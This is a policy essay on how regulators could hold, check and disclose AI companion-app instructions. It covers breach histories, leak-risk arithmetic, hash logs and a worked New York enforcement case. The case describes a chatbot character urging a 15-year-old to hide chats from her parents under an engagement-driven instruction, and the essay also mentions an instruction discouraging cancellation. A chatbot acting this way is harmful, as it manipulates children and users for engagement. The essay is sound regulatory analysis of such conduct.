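The third attack disrupted the Commission's payroll and other personnel systems for more than ten days. The Commission detected it on 22 October but confirmed it only on 19 November, after Politico reported it. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said at the time that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly. Four days later he announced that names and email addresses had leaked from EU Academy, a training website for outsiders, and that the scale was still unknown, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026).

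None of these announcements mentions files from AI developers. The Commission may keep such files on separate, better protected systems, but outsiders can't tell. An AI company that has to hand over a list of the words its filter blocks could reasonably ask the Commission whether it does.

The Dutch privacy regulator, which also coordinates the country's oversight of algorithms, was breached through Ivanti software in January 2026. The Dutch government (2026) later found signs of misuse, or couldn't rule it out, at several other bodies that used the software, including the medicines regulator. The stolen data the government described were employees' contact details, not drug companies' files.

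In the United States, hackers broke into the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are state insurance regulators. SC Media's *NAIC confirms cyberattack after ShinyHunters claims 3.1TB data theft* (2026) explains that the hackers used a flaw in Oracle software two weeks before Oracle released a fix, so prompt updating couldn't have prevented the attack. The association said that no personal information was taken. ShinyHunters, the group that claimed the theft, said it had taken personal information and put the data online.

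### Officials who misused their access

Encryption doesn't protect files from an official whose job includes reading them. Ron Harris tested gambling software for the Nevada Gaming Control Board in the early 1990s. He altered the board's testing equipment so that it installed a hidden program in the slot machines he was supposed to check. The program let anyone win by inserting coins in a particular order. Harris also studied the confidential code of an electronic keno game, a kind of lottery, and learned to predict its numbers.

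Harris got away with it for about two years, and the board's own controls didn't catch him. In January 1995 an accomplice won $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City and aroused suspicion by asking for cash and carrying no identification. Police arrested Harris soon afterwards, and he served about two years in prison.

Nearly 20 years later, Goldman Sachs received confidential bank supervision files through a friendship rather than a theft for money. Rohit Bansal left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and joined Goldman in July 2014. He was soon advising a bank he had recently supervised, even though the New York Fed had barred him from working on matters involving that bank until the next year. Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the New York Fed, sent him confidential documents about the bank, and Bansal shared some with his new colleagues.

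Goldman discovered this in late September, reported it and dismissed Bansal. He and Gross pleaded guilty to a minor offence and received probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016. The commercial misuse was clearer in this case than in most of the hacks, because Bansal's employer could use the documents to serve a client.

An official can also expose files without planning to profit. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Congress that an employee had sent records to a personal email account. The records covered about 256,000 customers of one company and included confidential information about roughly 45 other companies. The bureau said it had no evidence that the employee passed the records on.

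### Files released by mistake

In 2015 the Wall Street Journal asked the FTC for documents about its investigation of Google. The agency accidentally sent every other page of a 160-page confidential staff report, which drew on Google's internal documents. Three commissioners publicly expressed regret for the mistake. The Freedom of Information Act exempts material the FTC obtains by compulsory demand, but the exemption keeps that material confidential only if whoever prepares the release removes the right pages.

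Secrets also commonly leak through failed redaction. In 2007, FTC lawyers tried to stop the grocery chain Whole Foods from buying a competitor. They filed a document with black boxes over Whole Foods' business secrets but left the text underneath, so anyone could copy and read it. The European Commission made a similar mistake in January 2021 when it published its vaccine contract with AstraZeneca. Readers found some of the hidden text, including prices, in the file's bookmarks.

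A regulator that publishes part of Mira's instructions could easily expose the lines it meant to withhold, because covering text in the original file may leave it in place. The regulator should create a new file containing only the permitted lines and have a second person check it.

### Readers who broke court orders

Protective orders add lawyers and experts to the people who hold a secret. In 2012, Quinn Emanuel, Samsung's outside law firm in a patent case against Apple, sent Samsung an expert's report after failing to remove the confidential terms of Apple's patent licences with Nokia and other companies. Only outside lawyers were allowed to see those terms, but more than 50 Samsung employees received the report or could open it.

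The leak surfaced more than a year later. Nokia said a Samsung executive had told its negotiators in June 2013 that he knew the terms. In January 2014 the judge blamed the leak on the law firm's carelessness, but found too little evidence that Samsung had misused the information. The firm had to pay about $2 million of Apple's and Nokia's legal costs.

In December 2006, David Egilman deliberately leaked some of Eli Lilly's internal documents, which he held under a protective order as an expert witness for patients suing the company over its antipsychotic Zyprexa. He sent them to James Gottstein, an Alaskan lawyer who had subpoenaed them for an unrelated case, and Gottstein passed them to the New York Times. Within days, the newspaper reported that Lilly had played down the drug's links to weight gain and high blood sugar, which Lilly denied. Judge Jack Weinstein ordered the people involved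 to return the documents, but copies were already online. Egilman later paid Lilly $100,000.

The company lost its secrets, but patients learned about a possible danger to their health. An expert who read Mira's cancellation instruction might be similarly tempted to go to the press. Allowing experts to send such evidence to a regulator would give them a lawful alternative, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who thought the regulator was ignoring the evidence.

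### Why the public record is incomplete

Authorities can report only the breaches they find, and the OCC took about 20 months to discover its own breach. An official who reads a file and describes it to a friend may leave no trace.

Authorities also don't have to disclose every breach they discover. Most breach-notification laws protect personal data, so an agency that loses only a company's formula may have no duty to tell the public. The company usually has good reason to keep quiet too, because competitors would learn what to look for. Regnier defended the Commission's four-week silence by arguing that publicising its defences could weaken them. That is a fair reason for a short delay, but it also lets an authority postpone embarrassment.

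Outsiders often have to rely on the victim's account of what hackers took. In October 2026 an attack shut down the system that sends notices for American bankruptcy courts. Greig (2026), in *Federal bankruptcy courts contractor says no data stolen during cyber intrusion*, quoted the contractor, BAE Systems, as saying that no data had left the system. Nobody outside the investigation can check this claim, though it may well be true.

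The published cases could exaggerate the damage, because journalists count an intrusion as a breach even if the hackers never opened a secret file, as may have happened at CISA. But the cases nobody has found or reported probably more than offset this.

### Twenty-seven copies of one prompt

A secret becomes harder to keep as more authorities hold it. If each has a yearly chance *r* of leaking it, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* authorities leaks it within a year is

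1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Suppose one authority in each of the EU's 27 countries had a copy of Mira's instructions and a 2 percent yearly chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.98²⁷, or about 42 percent.

| Authorities with a copy | Chance of a leak within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 27 | 42% | 93% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% |

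The 2 percent is only an illustration, because no one has good figures for the real rate. Ofcom reported, in response to a public records request, one successful breach in five years and an average of 30,000 hacking attempts a week. A single breach is weak evidence of the yearly rate. One in five years works out to 20 percent a year, but an authority with a true rate of 2 percent would still have at least one breach in about a tenth of five-year periods. Most breaches also expose only some of an authority's files.

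Breaches may be more frequent in the future than they have been in the past. Martin reports that Artex, the AI hacking tool linked to the October attack on the Commission, has been free to download since July 2026. The FBI warned that some attackers using it had gone from choosing a target to controlling important accounts in under three hours.

The risks aren't really independent either, as the Dutch authorities found when they all used the same flawed program. If 27 authorities shared one program, and each year there was a 2 percent chance that a flaw in it would expose them all at once, the yearly chance of Mira's prompt leaking would be 2 percent, rather than the 42 percent it would be if the risks were independent. One leaked copy is enough to end the secret, so the other 26 would make no difference to Mira's maker. But many other companies would lose their secrets in the same week,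 and the authorities would all be repairing their systems when those companies needed help.

A single European database would avoid 27 separate copies, but it would be a much more attractive target, and officials in 27 countries would still have passwords to it. It would probably be safer for one authority to hold the file and answer the others' questions, sending the text only when an answer isn't enough.

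### A leaked prompt and a leaked formula

A company can use the same drug process or weedkiller formula for decades, so a leak can hurt it for that long. Mira's maker might replace its prompt every week, so if a hacker spent 20 months in the regulator's mailboxes, as happened at the OCC, most of the stolen versions would be out of date. Any lines that never changed would still be useful to a competitor.

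Information that goes out of date quickly can still be valuable to a thief who gets it early enough. The earnings figures in EDGAR were going to be public within hours or days, yet the hackers' group made millions from them. A competitor would gain much more from reading each new version of Mira's instructions on the day it went live than from reading an archive of old versions.

Leaked details of the safeguards would be more dangerous. If the regulator's files include the words that make Mira's filter block a sexual conversation with a child, an adult who had the list could avoid those words. The chemical plants' security plans are a closer comparison than drug formulas, because leaking a formula doesn't usually make the drug more dangerous to patients. The harm could also spread beyond one app, since thousands of operators may rely on the same developer's filter. It could last longer too,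 because a developer can't replace a filter as quickly as an operator can rewrite a sentence in its instructions.

Other leaks would mostly embarrass the company. If the line about cancelling leaked, it would hurt Mira's maker but help its users. A regulator should therefore protect filter rules much more strictly than persona text or sales instructions, regardless of which the company has marked as most secret.

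### Keeping less and deleting it sooner

Hackers can't steal a prompt that the regulator never collected. For most versions of a prompt, the regulator needs to hold only a salted hash, as long as the operator must keep the text and produce it on request. Inspectors can read word lists and filter thresholds on the developer's computers without taking copies. The SEC's EDGAR system held secrets it didn't need because test filings contained real figures, when invented ones would have checked the format just as well.

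The regulator should encrypt the texts it does need and keep the keys on a separate system, as CISA did. Staff shouldn't email the texts, because copies then sit in several mailboxes that one administrative account can open. The system should record each time someone opens a file in a log that the reader can't edit, and someone other than the reader's manager should check it for unusual activity. A log wouldn't have stopped Gross, who could open the files as part of his job, but it might have exposed him sooner.

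Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (2025) reports that at least 14 courts changed their filing procedures in 2025. Several went back to requiring paper copies of sealed documents, while the Eastern District of New York set up a separate online system for them, according to ABA Journal's *After PACER hack, judiciary takes 'special measures' and 'technical steps'*. Paper would suit a developer's filter rules, which few people need to read, but would be impractical for comparing hundreds of versions of a prompt. Repairing an old system can also be expensive. The federal courts are raising the fees for their online records to pay for an upgrade that could cost $800 million, according to Law360's *PACER Fees Will Rise To Fund Cyber Defense Upgrades*.

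The risk of a leak depends as much on how long an authority keeps a file as on how many copies exist. If the chance of a leak is 2 percent a year, a file kept for ten years has an 18 percent chance of leaking, compared with 0.5 percent for one deleted after three months. The regulator could delete texts that raised no concern after three months, keeping only their hashes, and keep passages under investigation until the case and any appeals had ended. Deletion achieves little unless it includes backups, email attachments and contractors' copies.

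American agencies can't set retention periods on their own, because federal law lets them destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved. An agency should get its schedule approved before it receives the first prompt. When a programme ends, the agency should destroy the programme's files unless they are needed for a pending case.

A quick warning after a leak is more useful to an AI operator than to most companies. Mira's maker could rewrite an exposed safeguard the day it learned of the leak, while a chemical plant can't move its storage tanks in a week. CISA sent its letters to chemical plants 146 days after it found the intrusion. The EU already requires its institutions to report significant incidents to CERT-EU within 24 hours. An AI regulator could warn submitters within the same time, even if it doesn't yet know what the hackers took.

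Punishment works better against insiders than against distant hackers. Fear of losing their careers probably deters most officials, and Goldman's fines gave other banks a strong reason to ask new employees where their documents came from. An AI regulator could also fine a company that uses a competitor's leaked file. But the hacker who broke into the SEC's EDGAR system in 2016 did so a year after the SEC had charged him with stealing unpublished press releases.

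## A combined scheme for operator instructions, worked through

Regulators need different methods to inspect different parts of a chatbot. They can read a page of instructions in minutes, but would learn nothing from reading model weights, which are billions of numbers.

The table below matches each item to the methods from earlier sections. A fine-tuned version is a model that a company has trained further on its own examples, such as chats in one character's voice.

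| Item | File | Hash only | Inspect on site | Disclose under an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base instructions | Yes: short, and they affect every user | No: officials need to read them | If the filed copy doesn't match a conversation | Yes: they can show intent |
| Persona variants | Only the parts that make them up | Yes: too many combinations to read | When a complaint involves one | The version the user had |
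| Filters and thresholds | Topics only: a leaked word list helps people evade the filter | Yes: proves which list was running | Yes: for the list itself | To outside experts only |
| Routing rules | In outline: when another model answers | Yes: exact rules may change often | Yes: inspectors can test the effect | If another model wrote the disputed reply |
| Retrieved documents | A list of sources | Yes, with saved copies: web pages disappear | A sample: some contain personal data | The passages behind the user's own chats |
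| Fine-tuned versions | A note on the training's purpose and data | Yes: identifies the version | Yes: tests can find habits that no text mentions | Training examples, to experts |
| Model weights | No: too valuable, and unreadable | Yes: identifies the model | Yes: tests on the developer's computers | Rarely: tests usually answer the question |

The row on fine-tuned versions closes a loophole, because a company could otherwise delete an instruction to discourage cancellation and train the model to do the same thing.

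### Thirty-six versions a week

Suppose the company behind Mira launches a second app, Campfire, with 12 characters. The company tests three wordings for goodbyes and subscriptions on different groups of users, called test arms. Every character appears in every arm, so the app has 36 assembled versions of its instructions. If they all change weekly, that makes 1,872 versions a year. An official who spent ten minutes on each would need 312 hours.

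Most of that reading would be repetition. If the base instructions take six of the ten minutes, the character three and the test arm one, an official could read the base instructions, the 12 characters and the three arms once each in 45 minutes. After that, the company would file only its changes, and software would highlight the new words.

The company would also log a salted hash of each of the 36 assembled versions every week. A year of these hashes would take about 120 kilobytes. Each month, the regulator's software would compare 300 random conversations with the log. If 1 in 200 didn't match, staff would investigate 18 mismatches a year. They would also read one complete version a month to look for harmful combinations of a character and a test arm.

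| Task | Amount in a year | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Read each part once | 16 texts | 45 minutes |
| Read the weekly changes | 51 sets, 10 minutes each | 8.5 hours |
| Read complete versions | 12, 10 minutes each | 2 hours |
| Look into mismatches | 18, 20 minutes each | 6 hours |
| Total | | 17.25 hours |

That is about an eighteenth of the original 312 hours. The least certain figure is the ten minutes for each week's changes. If the company rewrote every part every week, the total would rise to 47 hours. Either way, staff would need additional time to test the chatbot.

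If 5,000 operators each had as many versions as Campfire, reading every version would take about 950 full-time officials, compared with 52 under this scheme. The real number should be lower, because most operators have far fewer versions.

### A complaint about a 15-year-old

New York's new chatbot law is a good test of the scheme. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Hochul signed in October 2026, bans 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, including claiming a personal relationship with the user, making emotional appeals and encouraging secrecy. Under its text, the bill takes effect on 1 January 2027, but *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) gives June 2027. The example below is set in September 2027, when the law should be in force on either date.

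A mother finds that Theo, one of Campfire's characters, has asked her 15-year-old daughter to keep their chats secret. She copies the conversation's code from the app's menu and sends it to the complaints website that the law requires the attorney general to run.

An official uses the code to find the record behind Theo's reply. The record lists version 31 of the base instructions, the Theo persona, test arm B and a memory note from three days earlier that reads "argues with her mum about her phone". The company hands over the texts and their salts, and the resulting hashes match the log for the week of 6 September.

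None of the instructions mentions secrecy. The closest is a line in arm B: "If the user is about to leave, remind them of something only the two of you share." Together with the note about the mother, that line could easily have produced Theo's request. The note may also itself violate the law, which bans features that use a child's personal matters from an earlier session.

Inspectors then connect to the company's test system and run the same configuration with an invented 15-year-old user and the same memory note. Theo asks for secrecy in 36 of 200 conversations with arm B and 6 of 200 with arm A, a difference far too large to be chance. The inspectors also read the company's own results, which show that teenagers in arm B chatted for 11 percent longer and that a manager kept arm B for that reason. This evidence matters because the law bans outputs that put engagement ahead of a chatbot's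 safety rules, and a violation would be hard to prove from one chat.

The company replies that the girl had ticked a box saying she was an adult, but an operator may offer these features only after checking a user's age. Until the attorney general writes other rules, an operator can rely on users' own word only when they say they are minors.

In November, a journalist requests Campfire's instructions. The company has marked the whole file as a trade secret, so the attorney general's office asks it to justify the claim passage by passage. Under New York's public records law, a company has ten business days to make its case, bears the burden of proof and can go to court if it loses. The company drops its claim to the greeting but still wants to protect Theo's backstory and the line in arm B.

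The office agrees to withhold both. Competitors might well copy a line that kept users chatting for longer. But the company also argues that the office can't describe what the line did, and the office rejects that argument, because any user could see the effect in a chat. It publishes this summary:

> From 6 to 12 September 2027, one version of Campfire's instructions led the character Theo to ask some users under 18 to keep their chats from their parents. In tests, Theo did this in 18 percent of conversations, compared with 3 percent under another version in use that week. Users can check in the app's menu which version they had.

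The attorney general could also sue for up to $25,000 per violation. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If 400 minors had used arm B, the maximum would be $10 million at one violation per minor, and much more at one per conversation.

### What New York could do already

Several steps in this example depend on powers that New York doesn't have. The attorney general can subpoena the instructions and sue a company outside the state. But the chatbot law doesn't require conversation codes, filed templates, a log of hashes or copies of old instructions. Without them, Campfire's maker could have replaced arm B before the subpoena arrived, and nobody could have proved what the original text was.

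The law lets the attorney general write rules "necessary to effectuate and enforce" it. That power might cover a rule requiring operators to keep old versions for a year. A rule requiring every operator to file its instructions would be much easier to challenge in court, because the legislature never mentioned filing.

On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced ASSET, an AI enforcement unit to do this work. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will enforce the state's chatbot laws and lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, which covers advanced developers. It will also lend technical expertise to other investigations. ASSET was still recruiting when James announced it, so it will probably have to choose a few cases with clear evidence.

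### Powers elsewhere

Other authorities, too, can usually demand an operator's instructions once they suspect a violation, but they can't make the operator keep the records needed to check its answer.

| Place | After a complaint | Before any complaint |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Subpoena for the texts, then a lawsuit | No duty to file or log; possibly a rule on keeping old versions |
| California | Subpoena for the texts | Independent audits on child safety; no general duty to file instructions |
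| EU | National authorities can demand an operator's records; the Commission can examine the developer's model | No general duty for companion apps to file or log instructions |
| UK | Consumer and privacy regulators can demand records; Ofcom can if the Online Safety Act covers the app | No general duty to file or log |
| US federal law | The FTC can demand the texts | The FTC can order reports, but operators have no standing duty to file |
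| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Little that would reach Campfire | Audits, licences or tests for advanced models |

California has gone furthest in requiring checks before anyone complains. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit. An auditor would struggle to do that well without reading the instructions. The state could get most of the benefits of the hash log by having auditors check that those instructions are the ones in use.

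In the EU, national privacy regulators can demand whatever information they need to investigate how a company handles personal data, and a companion app's memory notes contain a lot of it. In 2025 Italy's regulator fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million, partly for not checking users' ages. The AI Act also bans systems that exploit children's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm. An authority investigating a suspected violation could ask for the instructions, but it would need evidence of serious harm to win its case.

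The European Commission's powers over developers could help when the fault lies in the underlying model. Under its regulation on AI proceedings, the Commission can take a model off the market as an urgent interim measure before it formally opens a case. If an operator's complaint about its developer led to the case, the Commission must let the operator comment before closing it.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer law and can demand documents. Since April 2025 it has also been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover without first going to court. These powers would suit Mira's line about cancelling better than Theo's request for secrecy, which has less to do with a purchase. Officials who improperly disclose what they obtain this way commit a crime, so British law already provides the confidentiality operators would want.

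In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven American companies, including Character.AI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they develop and approve chatbot characters and make money from users' engagement. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC could use the same power to ask for a year's worth of instructions, but each order covers only the companies it names.

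### The three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department for the most advanced models. MONITOR would require developers to get a licence before releasing such a model. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies. FRONTIER would rely on independent auditors and set no binding federal safety standards.

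None of the bills fits an app like Campfire well. *The Frontier Act*, the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines catastrophic risk partly as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A chatbot that isolates teenagers one at a time would rarely meet that definition. The bills could still help with the layers that the operator doesn't control. A SAFE AI evaluator who tested a model before release might notice that it tends to encourage secrecy whatever instructions an operator gives it.

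The July version of FRONTIER also provided for sharing developers' redacted audit reports with the federal regulator and with state attorneys general who opted in, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). A state office investigating Campfire could then see what auditors had already found about its developer. But the passage it needed might be redacted, and the state would then have to subpoena the rest.

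All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes her as calling SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling". But StateScoop describes a competing draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state AI laws. If Congress passed that draft without rules for operators, New York could lose its chatbot law without a comparable replacement.

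### What it would cost a small operator

New York's law has no exemption for small companies, so a student who builds a companion app could face the same duties as Campfire's maker. The law does exempt customer service bots and research tools that can't respond on other topics, and systems that businesses use internally.

An app with one template and four changes a year might need only two hours for its filings, and the model's host could supply the logging software. Legal fees would cost more. Campfire's maker would barely notice a $3,000 bill to justify a secrecy claim, but that is a tenth of the revenue of an app that earns $30,000 a year. Small operators should be able to mark a passage as secret and justify the claim only if someone wants to publish it. Some would mark too much, but no one would be interested in publishing most of their files.

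The regulator could exempt apps with fewer than, say, 10,000 monthly users from filing, but it should still require them to keep old instructions, because a child is no safer with a small app than with a large one. A year of Campfire's 1,872 versions, at 2,000 words each, would take up only about 22 megabytes. A company might split one app into 20 small ones to stay under the limit. New York's law partly addresses this by making affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged themselves to avoid responsibility.

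Lawsuits may worry small companies more than paperwork does. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill, which let users sue for punitive damages, created "unquantifiable litigation risk". The version Hochul signed leaves enforcement to the attorney general. That removes much of the risk, though a $25,000 penalty for a single violation could still close a student's business. A small operator that quickly fixes an honest mistake should probably get a warning first.

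### Officials who dislike a chatbot's politics

An official with access to prompts could realistically use it to punish companies for their chatbots' opinions. In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded internal documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He objected that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, and suggested that the companies might have broken consumer law. An official with a standing right to read every prompt would not have to demand them first.

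Federal purchasing rules carry a similar risk. The first draft of the General Services Administration's AI clause gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma" that models shouldn't favour. Crowell & Moring note that the June 2026 draft dropped the example but kept the requirement. That draft also required the government to give a vendor written notice, its reasons and time for a fix before ending a contract for bias. An AI regulator should have to do the same before it acts on anything it reads in a prompt.

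Courts offer some protection. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order that stopped the Texas attorney general from demanding records from Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticised X. The court thought the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. But Media Matters had to sue to get that protection, and a small operator might change its prompt to avoid the expense.

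It would be safer to limit what officials can see. An operator could divide its instructions into passages and hash each one with its own salt, then hash the results together:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*saltᵢ*, *passageᵢ*)  and  *R* = *H*(*h₁*, *h₂*, …, *hₙ*)

It would log only *R*. If the regulator asked about cancellation, the operator could hand over the passages on cancellation with their salts, plus the bare hashes of all the others. The regulator could recompute *R* and confirm that the passages came from the logged version, without reading what the prompt said about abortion or elections.

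The weakness is that a passage the operator withheld could contain a line about cancelling. Someone, preferably a judge or a career official who doesn't report to a politician, would have to read the whole text to rule that out. The regulator should also record who asked for each passage and which complaint prompted the request. It should publish the number of requests by subject, so that the public can see any sudden rise in requests for prompts about elections.

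### Publishing everything

A simpler rule would require operators to publish their instructions online. Regulators would have no secrecy claims to judge and no confidential files that could be stolen. Officials would see no more than anyone else, so they would have less power to abuse. Outsiders would also find problems that a small unit would miss. Uploading a text file would cost a small operator less than almost any other form of compliance.

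Publication wouldn't remove the need for a hash log, because the published text could differ from the text in use, as xAI's did in July 2025. Operators might also move their most questionable instructions into fine-tuning, where the public couldn't read them. And some secrecy is harmless, since people who chat with Theo might not want to read his backstory in advance.

The commercial objection is weaker for prompts than for most AI secrets. Musser points out that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection for AI weights, because a mathematical process produces them and copyright requires a human author. People write most prompts, though, so copyright might stop a competitor from copying several pages of Theo's character word for word. It wouldn't stop them using the same ideas in different words, and those ideas may be most of what the text is worth.

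Publication would still expose the state to takings claims, although Musser notes that states traditionally have more freedom to restrict property when they are protecting public health. That reasoning would support publishing instructions about suicide or children much better than publishing a character's jokes. He also advises lawmakers not to treat transparency as the answer to every problem, because they can regulate what a product does without forcing its maker to reveal how it works. New York's chatbot law mostly takes that approach.

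A compromise would be to publish only the passages that affect users' safety or money, such as those on children, self-harm, cancellation and paid promotion. In Campfire's case, those passages would probably be a small part of the text. The line in arm B might be left out, because it mentions none of those subjects, so officials would still need to read the unpublished text in confidence.

Operators could also choose to publish everything and log the hashes. The regulator could then excuse them from confidential filing, since it could download the instructions like anyone else. Many small operators would probably accept, because few of them have a prompt worth the cost of defending.
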